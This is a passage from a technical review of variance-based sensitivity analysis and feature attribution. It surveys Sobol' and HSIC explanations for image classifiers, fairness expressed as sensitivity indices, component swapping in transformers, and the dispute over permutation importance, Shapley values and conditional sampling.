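The clearest deliberate import concerns image classifiers. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, used total indices to show which parts of a picture determine a classifier's score for a given class. A photograph has far too many pixels for one index each, so they divided it into a grid of 11 by 11 regions. The inputs are 121 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each region, which set how much of the region stays visible. A full set of these numbers is a mask.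 For one image, the method

1. draws two tables of 32 masks from an evenly spread sequence of points;
2. builds a mixed table for each region by the usual column swap;
3. applies each mask to the image, fading every region towards a fixed colour such as black by the amount in the mask;
4. runs the classifier on every masked image and records the score for the class;
5. computes each region's total index with Jansen's formula and smooths the 121 values into a heat map.

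This takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 runs. RISE, then the leading method that needed only the classifier's outputs, took 8,000. RISE averages random on-off masks, weighting each by the score it produces.

With random draws, a sample of only 32 rows would give the total index of 2/3 in the worked example a standard error of about 0.3. For a heat map, however, the order of the regions matters most, and Fel and colleagues tested how soon that order settles. Using 500 images and a coarser grid of 7 by 7, they compared each method's maps from fewer runs with its map from 10,000 runs. After 1,000 runs, the rank correlation was 0.8 for the Sobol' maps and 0.65 for RISE. The Sobol' maps were therefore more stable, but the test did not measure whether they were accurate.

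Fel and colleagues used a deletion score to test whether the maps identify the right regions. They turned the pixels grey in order of importance and measured how fast the classifier's score fell. A faster fall gives a lower deletion score. The table gives the results on 2,000 ImageNet photographs for four classifiers published between 2014 and 2019. The integrated gradients method needs access to the network's derivatives.

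| Classifier | Random order | RISE | Sobol' total index | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 0.235 | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.123 |
| VGG16 | 0.168 | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.095 |
| EfficientNet | 0.124 | 0.119 | 0.104 | 0.091 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.137 | 0.114 | 0.107 | 0.093 |

The total index does better than RISE on every classifier, with half the runs. It matches integrated gradients on only one of the four, although Fel and colleagues say it can match that method. For EfficientNet, even a random order scores 0.124, so all the scores fall within a narrow range.

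Fel and colleagues also used the pointing game, which counts how often the highest point of the heat map falls inside a box that people have drawn around the object. On the COCO photographs with a ResNet50 classifier, the total index succeeded in 57.3% of cases and RISE in 54.7%, while always pointing at the centre of the picture succeeded in 27.8%. The total index took 6.4 seconds per explanation and RISE took 13.2. The pointing game is based on the assumption that the classifier relies on the same parts of the picture as a person would, which Fel and colleagues note is probably false.

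The difference between a region's total and first-order indices shows whether its effect depends on other regions. In a picture of a lynx, the tips of the ears mattered only when an eye was visible too. Neither index has a sign, so a region that lowers the score can rank as high as one that raises it. Fel and colleagues therefore tried a variant that hides one region at a time and takes the sign from how the score changes. The variant helped on photographs that contain several kinds of object, where hiding another object may change the score most. But it gave worse deletion scores on all four ImageNet classifiers.

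The results also depend on the distribution of the masks. For film reviews, Fel and colleagues removed words instead of using fading, and their masks removed half the words on average. Deleting one word at a time, the simplest alternative, identified the important words better, scoring 0.531 on the language model BERT against 0.662 for the total index (lower is again better). When they changed the masks to remove far fewer words, the total index improved to 0.527 on the same model and reviews.

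### Replacing variance with a kernel measure

*Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) kept the masks but replaced the total index with HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence between an input and the output. Its masks show or hide each region with equal probability, so HSIC in effect compares the distribution of the classifier's score when a region is visible with the distribution when the region is hidden.

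HSIC takes fewer runs than the total index, which needs a separate mixed table for each region. With p rows of masks and d regions, the total index takes p(d + 2) runs, while HSIC uses the same p runs for all the regions. Novello and colleagues used a grid of 7 by 7 regions. An HSIC explanation took 0.96 seconds with 764 runs and 1.67 seconds with 1,536, compared with 5.25 seconds for the Sobol' method and 8.43 for RISE. HSIC was therefore up to five times as fast as the Sobol' method and up to eight times as fast as RISE.

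Part of the gain over the Sobol' method may come from the grid size. With 49 regions and 32 rows, the Sobol' method would take 1,632 runs, hardly more than HSIC takes in its slower setting. But Novello and colleagues also compared the three methods on the same 7-by-7 grid, and HSIC needed the fewest runs to reach a stable ranking of the regions.

They scored the maps by deletion and by insertion. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels first, and a higher score is better.

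| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, EfficientNet | Insertion, EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 0.113 | 0.439 |
| Sobol' total index | 0.121 | 0.370 | 0.104 | 0.309 |
| HSIC, 1,536 runs | 0.105 | 0.481 | 0.094 | 0.366 |

HSIC has the best deletion scores and RISE the best insertion scores. The Sobol' maps score far worse on insertion. Novello and colleagues suggest that sharp maps score better on deletion and diffuse ones on insertion, so each score partly measures how sharp or diffuse a map is.

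On ResNet50, RISE now beats the Sobol' method on deletion too, reversing the earlier result. The Sobol' deletion scores for all four classifiers match those of Fel and colleagues to three decimals, even though the scores of RISE and integrated gradients have changed and the number of photographs has fallen from 2,000 to 1,000. Novello and colleagues may therefore have copied the Sobol' scores instead of recomputing them. If so, small differences in that row mean little.

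Computing HSIC one region at a time can miss a region that matters only in combination with another. With a kernel suited to on-off masks, however, HSIC can be decomposed as in ANOVA, and the interaction of two regions is their joint HSIC minus their two individual values. The same runs give the interactions for all 1,176 pairs of regions on the grid. In a picture of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers was 9.2, higher than the 8.2 of the highest-scoring single region, around the eye and forehead. A total index would show that the whiskers are involved in interactions but would not identify the other regions involved. Novello and colleagues chose the picture to illustrate the method, so it does not show how common such interactions are.

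### Independent masks and realistic images

Both methods avoid the problem of correlated inputs because the analyst draws the masks and can make their entries independent. Hoeffding's decomposition is then unique, and the column swap is valid. But neighbouring regions of a photograph depend strongly on one another, and real photographs do not contain 121 tiles that fade independently towards black. The classifier may therefore respond differently to masked images than to photographs.

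The indices correctly describe f on masked images. But if the blackened tiles themselves confuse the classifier, part of the variance comes from the masks rather than the content they hide. The deletion score cannot rule this out, because it also replaces parts of the picture with a flat colour. The method and the test may therefore agree only because they share the same unrealistic inputs.

Tests with people avoid this circularity. In his doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, which includes the Sobol' method, Fel (2024) reports that such heat maps did little to help users understand a model. They were sufficient for finding biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. One explanation Fel considers is that a heat map shows where the classifier's evidence is but not what the classifier detects there. He later studied methods that extract concepts from a network and then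 score them. He argues that the scoring still relies implicitly on attribution methods of this kind.

### Group fairness as a sensitivity index

Sensitivity analysis on photographs needs artificial inputs, but the features of a loan or hiring model already have meanings, and analysts often want to know about one of them. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues, 2021) expresses common criteria of group fairness as sensitivity indices of a protected attribute S, such as sex or age.

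| Criterion | Requirement | Quantity that should be zero |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical (demographic) parity | the output is independent of S | first-order index of S |
| No disparate treatment | S makes no difference once the other features are known | total index of S |
| Equality of odds | the output is independent of S among people with the same true outcome | variance of the group averages within each outcome |
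| No disparate mistreatment | prediction errors are equally large in all groups | first-order index of S, with the error as the output |

The first two criteria give different results in the unused-input example with age as x2, where age has a first-order index of 0.25 but a total index of 0. Bénesse and colleagues call this a bouncing effect because the attribute affects the output through another feature. Their example is college admission, where men and women may apply to different departments and some departments admit fewer applicants.

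The full and independent indices of Mara and Tarantola separate a feature's direct effect on the output from its association with the output through correlated features. In one simulation, the output is 0.7·X + 0.3·S, and X and S have a correlation of 0.5. The full index of S is 0.53 and its independent index is 0.09, so most of the association between S and the output comes through X.

A first-order index compares only group averages. This is enough for a yes-or-no decision, because the average is the acceptance rate. But a continuous score can have the same average in two groups and a much wider spread in one. Bénesse and colleagues therefore also use Cramér–von Mises indices, which are based on the yes-or-no output "the score is at most t" for each threshold t. The index is the variance that S explains in this output, averaged over the thresholds, divided by the output's total variance,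 averaged in the same way.

They applied these indices to a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using census records of 48,842 people. Age had the largest gap between its ordinary index and the version that excludes correlation. Sex also had a marked gap, so deleting the sex column alone will not remove its influence.

When fairness is measured by an index, a model can be called approximately fair if its index is below some small tolerance, but a suitable tolerance is hard to choose. Suppose a model accepts 60% of one group and 40% of another. If the groups are equally large, the variance of the two rates is 0.01 and the variance of the decision is 0.25, so the first-order index is only 0.04. If the second group makes up a tenth of the applicants, the index falls to about 0.015, although its members are still accepted at the same rate. With a tolerance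 of 0.02, the model would count as approximately fair in the second case but not in the first. Because the index depends on group sizes, the lower index that Bénesse and colleagues find for race than for sex does not by itself mean a smaller gap between groups.

The indices also extend to combinations of attributes. If the output is the product of two attributes S1 and S2, as in the earlier example with values of −1 and 1, each can have a first-order index of zero although the pair determines the output completely. A total index of zero for S1 rules out any such interaction. It does not guarantee fairness for every combination that includes S1, although Bénesse and colleagues state that it does. If the output is S2, the total index of S1 is zero, but the pair still determines the output completely, which is unfair by their own definition.

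### Replacing and deleting the components of a transformer

An analyst with access to a network's internals can treat its parts as the inputs. A transformer, the type of network used in current language models, consists of layers that each contain an attention block, which moves information between words, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. Every block adds a vector to a running total, from which the network computes its prediction. The usual way to score a block is to set its vector to zero and measure how much the output worsens.

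Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compared this deletion with a replacement. The output Y is the margin by which the model prefers the correct next word to a wrong one. For each prompt, they picked a donor, another prompt with a similar margin and similar overall contributions from the layers. They then replaced one block's vector at the last position with the vector that the same block produces for the donor, and let the rest of the computation continue. The score has the form of Jansen's formula:

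swap index = E[ (Y − Y_swap)² ] / (2 · Var(Y))

The zeroing index is defined the same way, with Y_zero in place of Y_swap. Guo and colleagues computed both indices from 500 pairs of prompts for each of three tasks: recalling facts, working out which of two people a sentence refers to, and continuing a repeated pattern.

GPT-2 small has 24 blocks, an attention block and an MLP block in each of its 12 layers. On factual recall, the first layer's MLP block ranked 1st by the new method, 9th by zeroing, 11th by a method that measures each block's direct contribution to the answer, and 13th by a method based on derivatives. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", the model's first choice is the correct answer, "Yahoo". When this block's vector was replaced with the one from a prompt about where the Cologne Carnival can be found, "Yahoo" fell to 95th place.

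To find out what the block carries, Guo and colleagues chose donors that shared either the sentence's subject or its relation, such as "is a citizen of".

| Donor prompt | Swap index, first MLP block | Swap index, attention block of the tenth layer |
|---|---|---|
| Different subject and relation | 0.214 | 0.067 |
| Same subject | 0.172 | 0.014 |
| Same relation | 0.081 | little change |

The first MLP block is more sensitive to the relation, and the late attention block is more sensitive to the subject. These roles depend on the task. When the model has to work out which person a sentence refers to, deleting the first MLP block does more damage than replacing its vector.

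Guo and colleagues interpret a swap index above the zeroing index as a sign that the block transports content, since wrong content does more harm than no content. Suppose a block adds c + v to the margin, where c is the same for every prompt and v varies around zero with variance s². Swapping between unrelated prompts changes the margin by the difference of two values of v, whose mean square is 2s². Zeroing removes c + v, whose mean square is c² + s². The swap index is therefore larger exactly when s² exceeds c², so the comparison measures whether the varying part of the contribution outweighs the constant part. Guo and colleagues prove a more general version with error terms.

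In this simple model, the swap index can be at most twice the zeroing index. Guo and colleagues report a ratio of 2.31 for the first MLP block, so sampling error or effects outside the simple model must account for the excess. When they kept only the two blocks ranked highest by the swap index and zeroed the other 22, the trained model still gave the right answer in 70.0% of cases, compared with 57.4% when they kept the two ranked highest by the zeroing index.

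The blocks are far from independent, because each one computes its vector from what earlier blocks have written. Guo and colleagues therefore define an ideal index as the total index that a block would have if the vectors of all the blocks kept their own distributions but were independent. They then bound the distance between the swap index and this ideal:

| swap index − ideal index | ≤ (16·B·ε_int + 3·ε_dep) / v_0

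B is the maximum size of the output, and v_0 is a lower bound on the output variance under independence. The fidelity error ε_int measures how far the actual swap is from a clean replacement of one block's vector. The dependence error ε_dep measures how much the output variance and the mean squared change differ between the joint distribution of the blocks and the product distribution. Matching donors carefully reduces ε_int but not ε_dep.

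The bound can easily be too loose to help. If B and v_0 are both 10, a fidelity error of 0.1 alone makes it 1.6, but an index between 0 and 1 cannot be off by more than 1 anyway. Guo and colleagues checked the bound on an artificial network with two blocks, where the actual errors stayed well below it. The ideal index cannot exceed 1, so for the real networks they discard any block whose index does, although an index below 1 can also be far from the ideal. Indices above 1 occurred in 3 of the 72 combinations of block and task in GPT-2 small, none of them on factual recall.

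The matching also shifts the estimate away from the ideal index and towards a different quantity. Guo and colleagues describe the donors as an approximation to conditional sampling, which accounts for dependence between the inputs, whereas the ideal index ignores it. In the two-input sum with a correlation of 0.5, conditional sampling gives each input a total index of 0.25, but the ideal index is 0.5.

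The experiments cover only single-token answers (a token is a word or piece of a word) and changes at one position in the prompt. They use two small models, GPT-2 small from 2019, with about 124 million parameters, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, with about 1.5 billion. The leading block for factual recall is in the first layer of both models, but it is the MLP block in GPT-2 small and the attention block in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

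## The dispute over realistic and unrealistic inputs, from 2019

The total index of the two-input sum is 0.25 or 0.5, depending on a choice that arises with every trained model. To measure what a feature contributes, the analyst must remove it, but f still needs a value in its place. The analyst can follow the product law and draw that value independently of the other features in the row, as permutation importance and partial dependence do, or follow the joint law and draw it from its distribution given the other features.

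Suppose x1 and x2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.95. They differ by more than 1 in about 0.2% of real rows, but in 48% of rows after the analyst shuffles one column. Nearly half of the model's outputs are then for combinations of inputs that were very rare in its training data.

Drawing from the joint distribution keeps the rows realistic. Given x2, the new x1 has mean 0.95·x2 and a standard deviation of only 0.31. But because x2 predicts x1 so closely, if f = x1, x2 explains 90% of the output variance on its own, even though f does not use it.

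Researchers defended both options in 2019, and the dispute is still unresolved. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says this choice is often the most consequential one in attribution based on Shapley values.

### Extrapolation in forests and neural networks

The best-known case against shuffling is by Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. A 2021 version, written with Siyu Zhou, has the title "Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation". They simulated data from a formula, so that the correct ranking of the features was known:

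y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

Every feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Only x1 and x2 can depend on each other, through a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0 or 0.9. Hooker and Mentch used data sets of 2,000 rows to train a random forest (an average of many decision trees), a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear regression. They then ranked the features by permutation importance and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations.

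Without correlation, all three models gave the correct order. With a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, although all five have the same coefficient. They also often ranked x1 and x2 above x9, which has a larger coefficient. The linear regression still gave the correct order. Hooker and Mentch prove that for a least-squares fit, the permutation importance of a feature is proportional to its squared coefficient times its variance, regardless of the correlations. So shuffling does no harm if the fitted function stays correct outside the data.

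In a second experiment, x1 and x2 had a coefficient of 0.8, which should put them at an average rank of 4, counting from the least important. Larger samples eliminated the error in their rank when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, the average rank never fell below 5, even with 5,000 rows.

To explain the error, Hooker and Mentch trained forests on 200 rows of the unused-input example, y = x1 plus a little noise, with a correlation of 0.9. A decision tree divides the input space into rectangles and predicts the average target of the training rows in each. No training rows have a high x1 and a low x2, so a rectangle that covers this corner has to extend to where the data are. In some trees it includes rows where both features are high, and in others rows where both are low. The forest averages the two kinds of tree, so its prediction in the corner depends on x2. Neural networks'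 predictions outside the data varied greatly from one training run to the next, which can also inflate the scores.

For the exact function f = x1, the product law correctly gives x2 a score of zero. For the trained forest, it gives x2 a positive score because the forest uses x2 in the empty corner. This score describes the forest correctly, but a scientist should not conclude from it that x2 matters.

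Hooker and Mentch recommend drawing the feature from its conditional distribution, or training a new model after dropping or shuffling it. Each option requires an extra model of either the target or the feature. In an analysis of hourly bicycle rentals with 14 features, temperature ranked high by ordinary permutation importance but low when they shuffled it and retrained the forest.

These alternatives do not recover the coefficients either. For normal features with a correlation of 0.9, conditional drawing reduces the score to 19% of its value under shuffling. A feature with a coefficient of 1 then gets the same score as an uncorrelated feature with a coefficient of 0.44, which would rank x1 and x2 below x7. Hooker and Mentch acknowledge this effect and suggest removing correlated features in pairs as well.

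Opposition to shuffling has continued. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) describe importance measures that rely on shuffling as flawed. Their proposed replacements include a conditional version of permutation importance and a method based on knockoffs, which are artificial copies of features that keep the dependence among them but carry no extra information about the target.

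### Shapley values for single predictions

The same disagreement arose over explanations of single predictions, such as one applicant's credit score. Here the features share the difference between the prediction for one row, x*, and the average prediction. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularised this use of Shapley's rule in 2017 with a method and software package called SHAP. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, follow their definition of the value of a group of features A:

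v(A) = E[ f(x) | x_A = x*_A ]

Aas and colleagues consider an exact calculation over all 2^d groups of features impractical when d exceeds about ten. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, uses the fact that Shapley values solve a weighted least-squares problem in which most groups have very little weight. With ten features, a group of one has 70 times the weight of a group of five. The method therefore samples groups in proportion to their weights and solves the least-squares problem using only the sampled groups.

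Kernel SHAP also needs the values v(A), which it estimates by assuming that the features are independent. It keeps the features in A at their values in x*, fills in the others from randomly chosen training rows, and averages the model's outputs. Aas and colleagues argue that this can give very wrong explanations when features are dependent, even for a linear model. They instead estimate the distribution of the other features conditional on those in A. One of their estimators assumes that the features are normally distributed, and another gives more weight to training rows that resemble x* in the features in A.

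The two approaches differ even on the unused-input example, where f = x1 and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.5. Under the joint distribution, x2 receives 0.25·x2 and x1 receives the rest.

| Row | Output | Product law, credit of x1 and x2 | Joint law, credit of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = −1 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1.25 and −0.25 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 2 | 0 | 0 and 0 | −0.50 and 0.50 |

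The last row has an average output, so there is nothing to explain, and the product law gives neither feature any credit. The joint law gives x2 a credit of 0.5, because someone who learned x2 first would expect an output of 1, and then gives x1 a credit of −0.5 to cancel it. These credits describe how an observer's expectation changes as the features become known, which is reasonable to want to know, but they would mislead an applicant who took the 0.5 to mean that x2 had raised the model's output.

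### The causal argument for the product law

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reject the joint law for this purpose. In their main example, f = x1, and the two features are always equal, each being 0 or 1 with equal probability. With conditional expectations, the Shapley value of x2 is x1/2 − 1/4, which is either 1/4 or −1/4, the same as for x1. With the product law, the Shapley value of x2 is zero. Sundararajan and Najmi had already noted the problem in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), which compares the Shapley values that different value functions produce for the same model.

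Janzing and colleagues add a causal justification. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers that someone enters into the algorithm. The two normally coincide, but an analyst can change an entry without changing the person. The entries cause the output, because the computer calculates it from them, and changing one entry leaves the others as they were. In the notation of Judea Pearl, where do(x_A = x*_A) means setting the entries in A by hand,

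E[ Y | do(x_A = x*_A) ] = E[ f(x*_A, x_rest) ]

where x_rest follows its ordinary distribution, without conditioning on x*_A. This is the average that Kernel SHAP computes. Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg and Lee's software was right and their theory wrong, and that attempts to improve the approximation would make it worse. The entries in x_rest keep their dependence on one another and lose only their dependence on x_A, so the product law applies between the two groups and not within them.

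The argument has the considerable advantage of requiring no knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world. It establishes what changing an entry does to the output, but not that an average over mostly unrealistic rows is a useful summary. For the forest with the empty corner, that average would depend partly on predictions that no real applicant will receive.

Janzing and colleagues also tested the two options on linear models, using simulated normal features and smartphone measurements of human activity. They defined a feature's correct contribution as its coefficient times its distance from its mean, and results under the product law came much closer to it. But for a linear model this contribution is exactly the Shapley value under the product law, so the only possible errors under that law were errors of estimation. Aas and colleagues likewise measured accuracy against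 "true" Shapley values that they had defined by conditional expectations, so neither set of experiments can show which definition is better.

### Choosing by purpose

Hugh Chen and co-authors argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice between the product law and the joint law depends on the application. According to *RKHS-SHAP* (2021), their view is that explanations are true to the model under the product law and true to the data under the joint law.

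The unused-input example supports this. A developer who wants to know why f produced a strange output should get 1 and 0, because correcting an error in x2 would not change the output. Someone who wants to know what can be learned about a person's score from x2 should get a nonzero answer. The loan regulator from earlier may need both answers.

The phrase "true to the data" is too strong, however, because the conditional value function depends on f and the joint distribution of the features but not on the target. In the earlier case of f = x1 fitted to pure noise, it would still divide credit between x1 and a correlated x2, although neither is related to the target.

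### Adding a causal graph of the features

Neither law shows what would happen if a person's feature changed in the world. Suppose x1 is income, x2 is education, and the model uses only income. Entering a different education level in the form does not change the score, but getting more education may raise a person's income and therefore the score. The correlation between income and education is not enough to establish whether it would, because income might instead affect education, or family background might affect both.

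*Causal Shapley Values* (2020), by Tom Heskes and co-authors, uses a causal graph of the features to answer this question. The value of a group is the expected output after intervening on the real features in that group, which also changes whatever those features cause. The next table applies this to the row x1 = 1, x2 = 1 of the unused-input example.

| Source of the correlation | Credit of x1 | Credit of x2 |
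|---|---|---|
| x2 causes x1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| x1 causes x2 | 1 | 0 |
| A third factor causes both | 1 | 0 |

The result matches the joint law if x2 causes x1, and the product law in the other two cases. The method also separates a feature's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through other features. In the top row of the table, the entire 0.25 is an indirect effect.

An alternative called asymmetric Shapley values uses only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If x2 causes x1, x2 is always learned first, and each feature receives 0.5. The same graph can therefore give different shares depending on the method. The graph also has to come from outside knowledge, because f and the joint distribution are the same in all three rows of the table.

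### What permutation importance converges to

Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, show that permutation importance does not become correct as the fitted model improves, even though extrapolation is a fault of the model. MDA, or mean decrease in accuracy, is the usual name for permutation importance in random forests. They assume that every combination of feature values has a positive density, so that with enough data the forest has no empty regions and approaches the correct regression function m.

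Let m be the value of this function for a real row, and m′ its value after x_i has been replaced by a draw from another row. As the sample grows, permutation importance approaches

E[ (m − m′)² ] = E[ Var(m | x_−i) ] + E[ Var(m′ | x_−i) ] + E[ ( E[m | x_−i] − E[m′ | x_−i] )² ]

The identity holds because m and m′ are independent once the other features are known. Their mean squared difference is then the sum of their variances plus the squared difference of their means.

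Of the three parts, the variance of m given the other features is the numerator of the total index, which is the explained variance lost without x_i. The variance of m′ is the same quantity when x_i varies independently of the other features. The squared difference of means, called the shift here, measures how far shuffling moves the average output for given values of the other features. Bénard and colleagues find no clear interpretation of the shift as a measure of importance. When the features are independent, the shift is zero, which leaves the earlier result, 2·Var(Y)·T_i.

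The table gives the parts for x1 when both features are standard normal.

| Function | Correlation | Lost variance | Variance after shuffling | Shift | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x1 + x2 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.81 | 2 |
| x1·x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x1·x2 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 1 | 2.43 | 3.62 |

For the sum, the shift exactly replaces the variance that correlation removes, so permutation importance still reflects the coefficient. Bénard and colleagues accept permutation importance as a reasonable way to rank features for interpretation in this case. For the product, correlation reduces the lost variance by 81% but raises permutation importance by 81%.

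Software packages also compute different versions of permutation importance. Scikit-learn measures the error of the whole forest on separate test data, while Breiman's original version measures the error of each tree on the rows it did not train on. Both versions approach the formula above. A third version, by Ishwaran and Kogalur, shuffles separately for each tree and averages the trees' predictions before measuring the error. The averaging removes the variance after shuffling but not the shift.

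### The Sobol-MDA

Bénard and colleagues want a measure for selecting a small set of features that predicts well. For this purpose they choose the total index, because it gives the loss from dropping one feature while keeping the rest. Training a new forest without each feature would estimate it, but the computation grows with the square of the number of features. Their Sobol-MDA estimates it from the original forest:

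1. When a row reaches a split on x_i, it goes down both branches, so it ends in several of the tree's final cells.
2. The tree's new prediction is the average target of the training rows that fall in all of those cells.
3. The forest averages these predictions over the trees that did not train on the row.

This amounts to erasing the tree's divisions along x_i. The score is the resulting increase in mean squared error, divided by the variance of the target:

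Sobol-MDA_i = ( mean of (Y − forest without x_i)² − mean of (Y − forest)² ) / Var(Y)

No row contains an artificial value. Bénard and colleagues prove that the score converges to the total index. Their proof assumes slight changes to how the trees grow and a strict limit on the number of final cells in each tree.

They tested it on five normal features and the function

m = 1.5·x1·x2 if x3 > 0, and x4·x5 if x3 < 0

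with a correlation of 0.9 between x1 and x2 and 0.6 between x4 and x5. Noise made up 10% of the target's variance. The table gives averages over ten forests, each with 300 trees and 3,000 rows. Permutation importance is Breiman's version, divided by 2·Var(Y) to make it comparable.

| Feature | True total index | Permutation importance, limit | Permutation importance, estimate | Sobol-MDA | Retrained forest |
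|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| x4 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| x5 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| x1 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| x2 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

x1 and x2 have the lowest total indices because each is largely predictable from the other, but they rank first in the limit of permutation importance. The actual forests' scores were far below that limit because the forests had to extrapolate for many shuffled rows. Extrapolation lowered the scores here but raised them in Hooker and Mentch's experiments, so no simple correction will undo its effect.

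A harder test had 200 features in five independent groups of 40, with correlations of 0.8 inside each group. The target used one feature from each group, and each data set had 1,000 rows. The Sobol-MDA ranked the five relevant features as the top five in 90% of cases. Ishwaran and Kogalur's version did so in 33%, and Breiman's never did. Because the function is a sum, permutation importance would give the right ranking with unlimited data, so its failure here comes from the finite sample. Retraining also never succeeded, but the comparison is not evidence against retraining in general. Bénard and colleagues attribute the failure to their particular procedure, which splits the data several times and so produces very noisy estimates.

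### Conditional permutation

The Sobol-MDA works only for forests. Carolin Strobl and co-authors proposed a more general repair in 2008, which is to permute a feature conditionally on the others. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, analyse a simple way to do it. The analyst fits a model that predicts x_i from the other features, then adds to each prediction the error, or residual, from a randomly chosen row:

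new x_i = prediction from x_−i + residual of another row

In the two-input examples, a row with x2 = 1 has a predicted x1 of 0.5. If the other row's residual is −0.3, the new x1 is 0.2. The score is again the resulting increase in the model's error.

The new rows follow the features' joint distribution only if the distribution of the residuals does not depend on the other features. This holds when the features are jointly normal, but not in the earlier example, where x2 equals x1 with probability 3/4 and −x1 otherwise. There, the prediction of x2 is 0.5·x1 and the residual is either 0.5·x1 or −1.5·x1, so adding a residual from another row to the prediction usually produces an impossible pair.

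If the sampling and the model are both correct, the old and new outputs are independent draws given the other features, so Jansen's argument applies again. Conditional permutation importance under squared loss therefore converges to 2·Var(Y)·T_i. Ordinary permutation importance satisfies this formula only when the features are independent. For the two-input sum, the conditional version gives 1.5, compared with 2 for ordinary shuffling.

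Reyero Lobo and colleagues generalise this to an estimator called Sobol-CPI, which draws k new values of x_i for each row and averages the model's outputs before computing the error. With more draws, the average approaches the best prediction without x_i. The increase in error converges to

(1 + 1/k) · Var(Y) · T_i

because an average of k draws still has 1/k of the variance of a single draw. Multiplying by k/(k + 1) removes the excess. With k = 1, this simply halves the ordinary conditional score. More draws estimate the size of an important feature's index more precisely, while a single draw is better for detecting features that add nothing.

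That advantage comes from a property called double robustness. If x_i adds no information about the target once the other features are known, its score approaches zero when either the model or the conditional sampling is right. If the model ignores x_i, replacing x_i changes nothing, however bad the new values are. If the sampling is right, the new rows have the same joint distribution with the target as the real ones, so the model's average error is the same. Retraining without the feature lacks this protection because it compares two separately trained models, whose errors need not cancel. In linear models with normal features, the bias of conditional permutation for such a feature shrinks as 1/n², where n is the training sample size, while the bias of retraining shrinks only as 1/n.

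Reyero Lobo and colleagues tested the methods on 50 normal features, with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours and a target much like the one in Bénard and colleagues' five-feature test. Conditional permutation and retraining both converged to a relevant feature's total index, but the retraining methods varied more for irrelevant features. Ordinary permutation importance also correctly gave irrelevant features a score of zero, so the error that Hooker and Mentch found does not always occur at moderate correlations. On breast cancer data with an added irrelevant feature, that feature's Sobol-CPI scores stayed at zero as its correlation with the real features increased.

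*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) describes the total index as suitable for variable selection and the single-draw Sobol-CPI as a strong candidate for scientific discovery, because it reduces the risk of false positives.

In an audit, however, double robustness can be a drawback because it can hide the model's use of a feature. Suppose the target is x1 plus noise, the features have a correlation of 0.5, and the trained model is f = 0.8·x1 + 0.2·x2. With correct conditional sampling, x2 scores zero because it adds no information about the target once x1 is known. Ordinary shuffling raises the mean squared error by 0.04, which shows that the model uses x2. If x2 is age and the law forbids a lender to use it, an auditor who relied on the conditional score would clear a model that breaks the law.

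## Unknown data-generating processes and indices estimated from data, from 2015

An analyst who draws a feature from its conditional distribution has to know that distribution, and with real data must estimate it from a sample. This leaves the analyst uncertain about the joint distribution of the inputs and about their true relation to the target. More data from the same source helps reduce both uncertainties, but it cannot show whether the joint distribution will stay the same once people use the model.

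### An unknown joint law

Suppose an analyst knows that the inputs in the two running examples are standard normal but must estimate their correlation from 100 rows. If the estimate is 0.5, its standard error is (1 − 0.5²)/√100 = 0.075, so the true correlation plausibly lies between 0.35 and 0.65.

| Index | Correlation 0.35 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index of each input, f = x1 + x2 | 0.675 | 0.75 | 0.825 |
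| Total index of each input, f = x1 + x2 | 0.325 | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| Shapley effect of each input, f = x1 + x2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley effect of the unused input, f = x1 | 0.06 | 0.125 | 0.21 |

The analyst knows f exactly here, so all of this uncertainty comes from the joint distribution of the inputs. The relative uncertainty is much larger for the total index than for the first-order index. The Shapley effects of the sum are unaffected only because the two inputs are symmetric.

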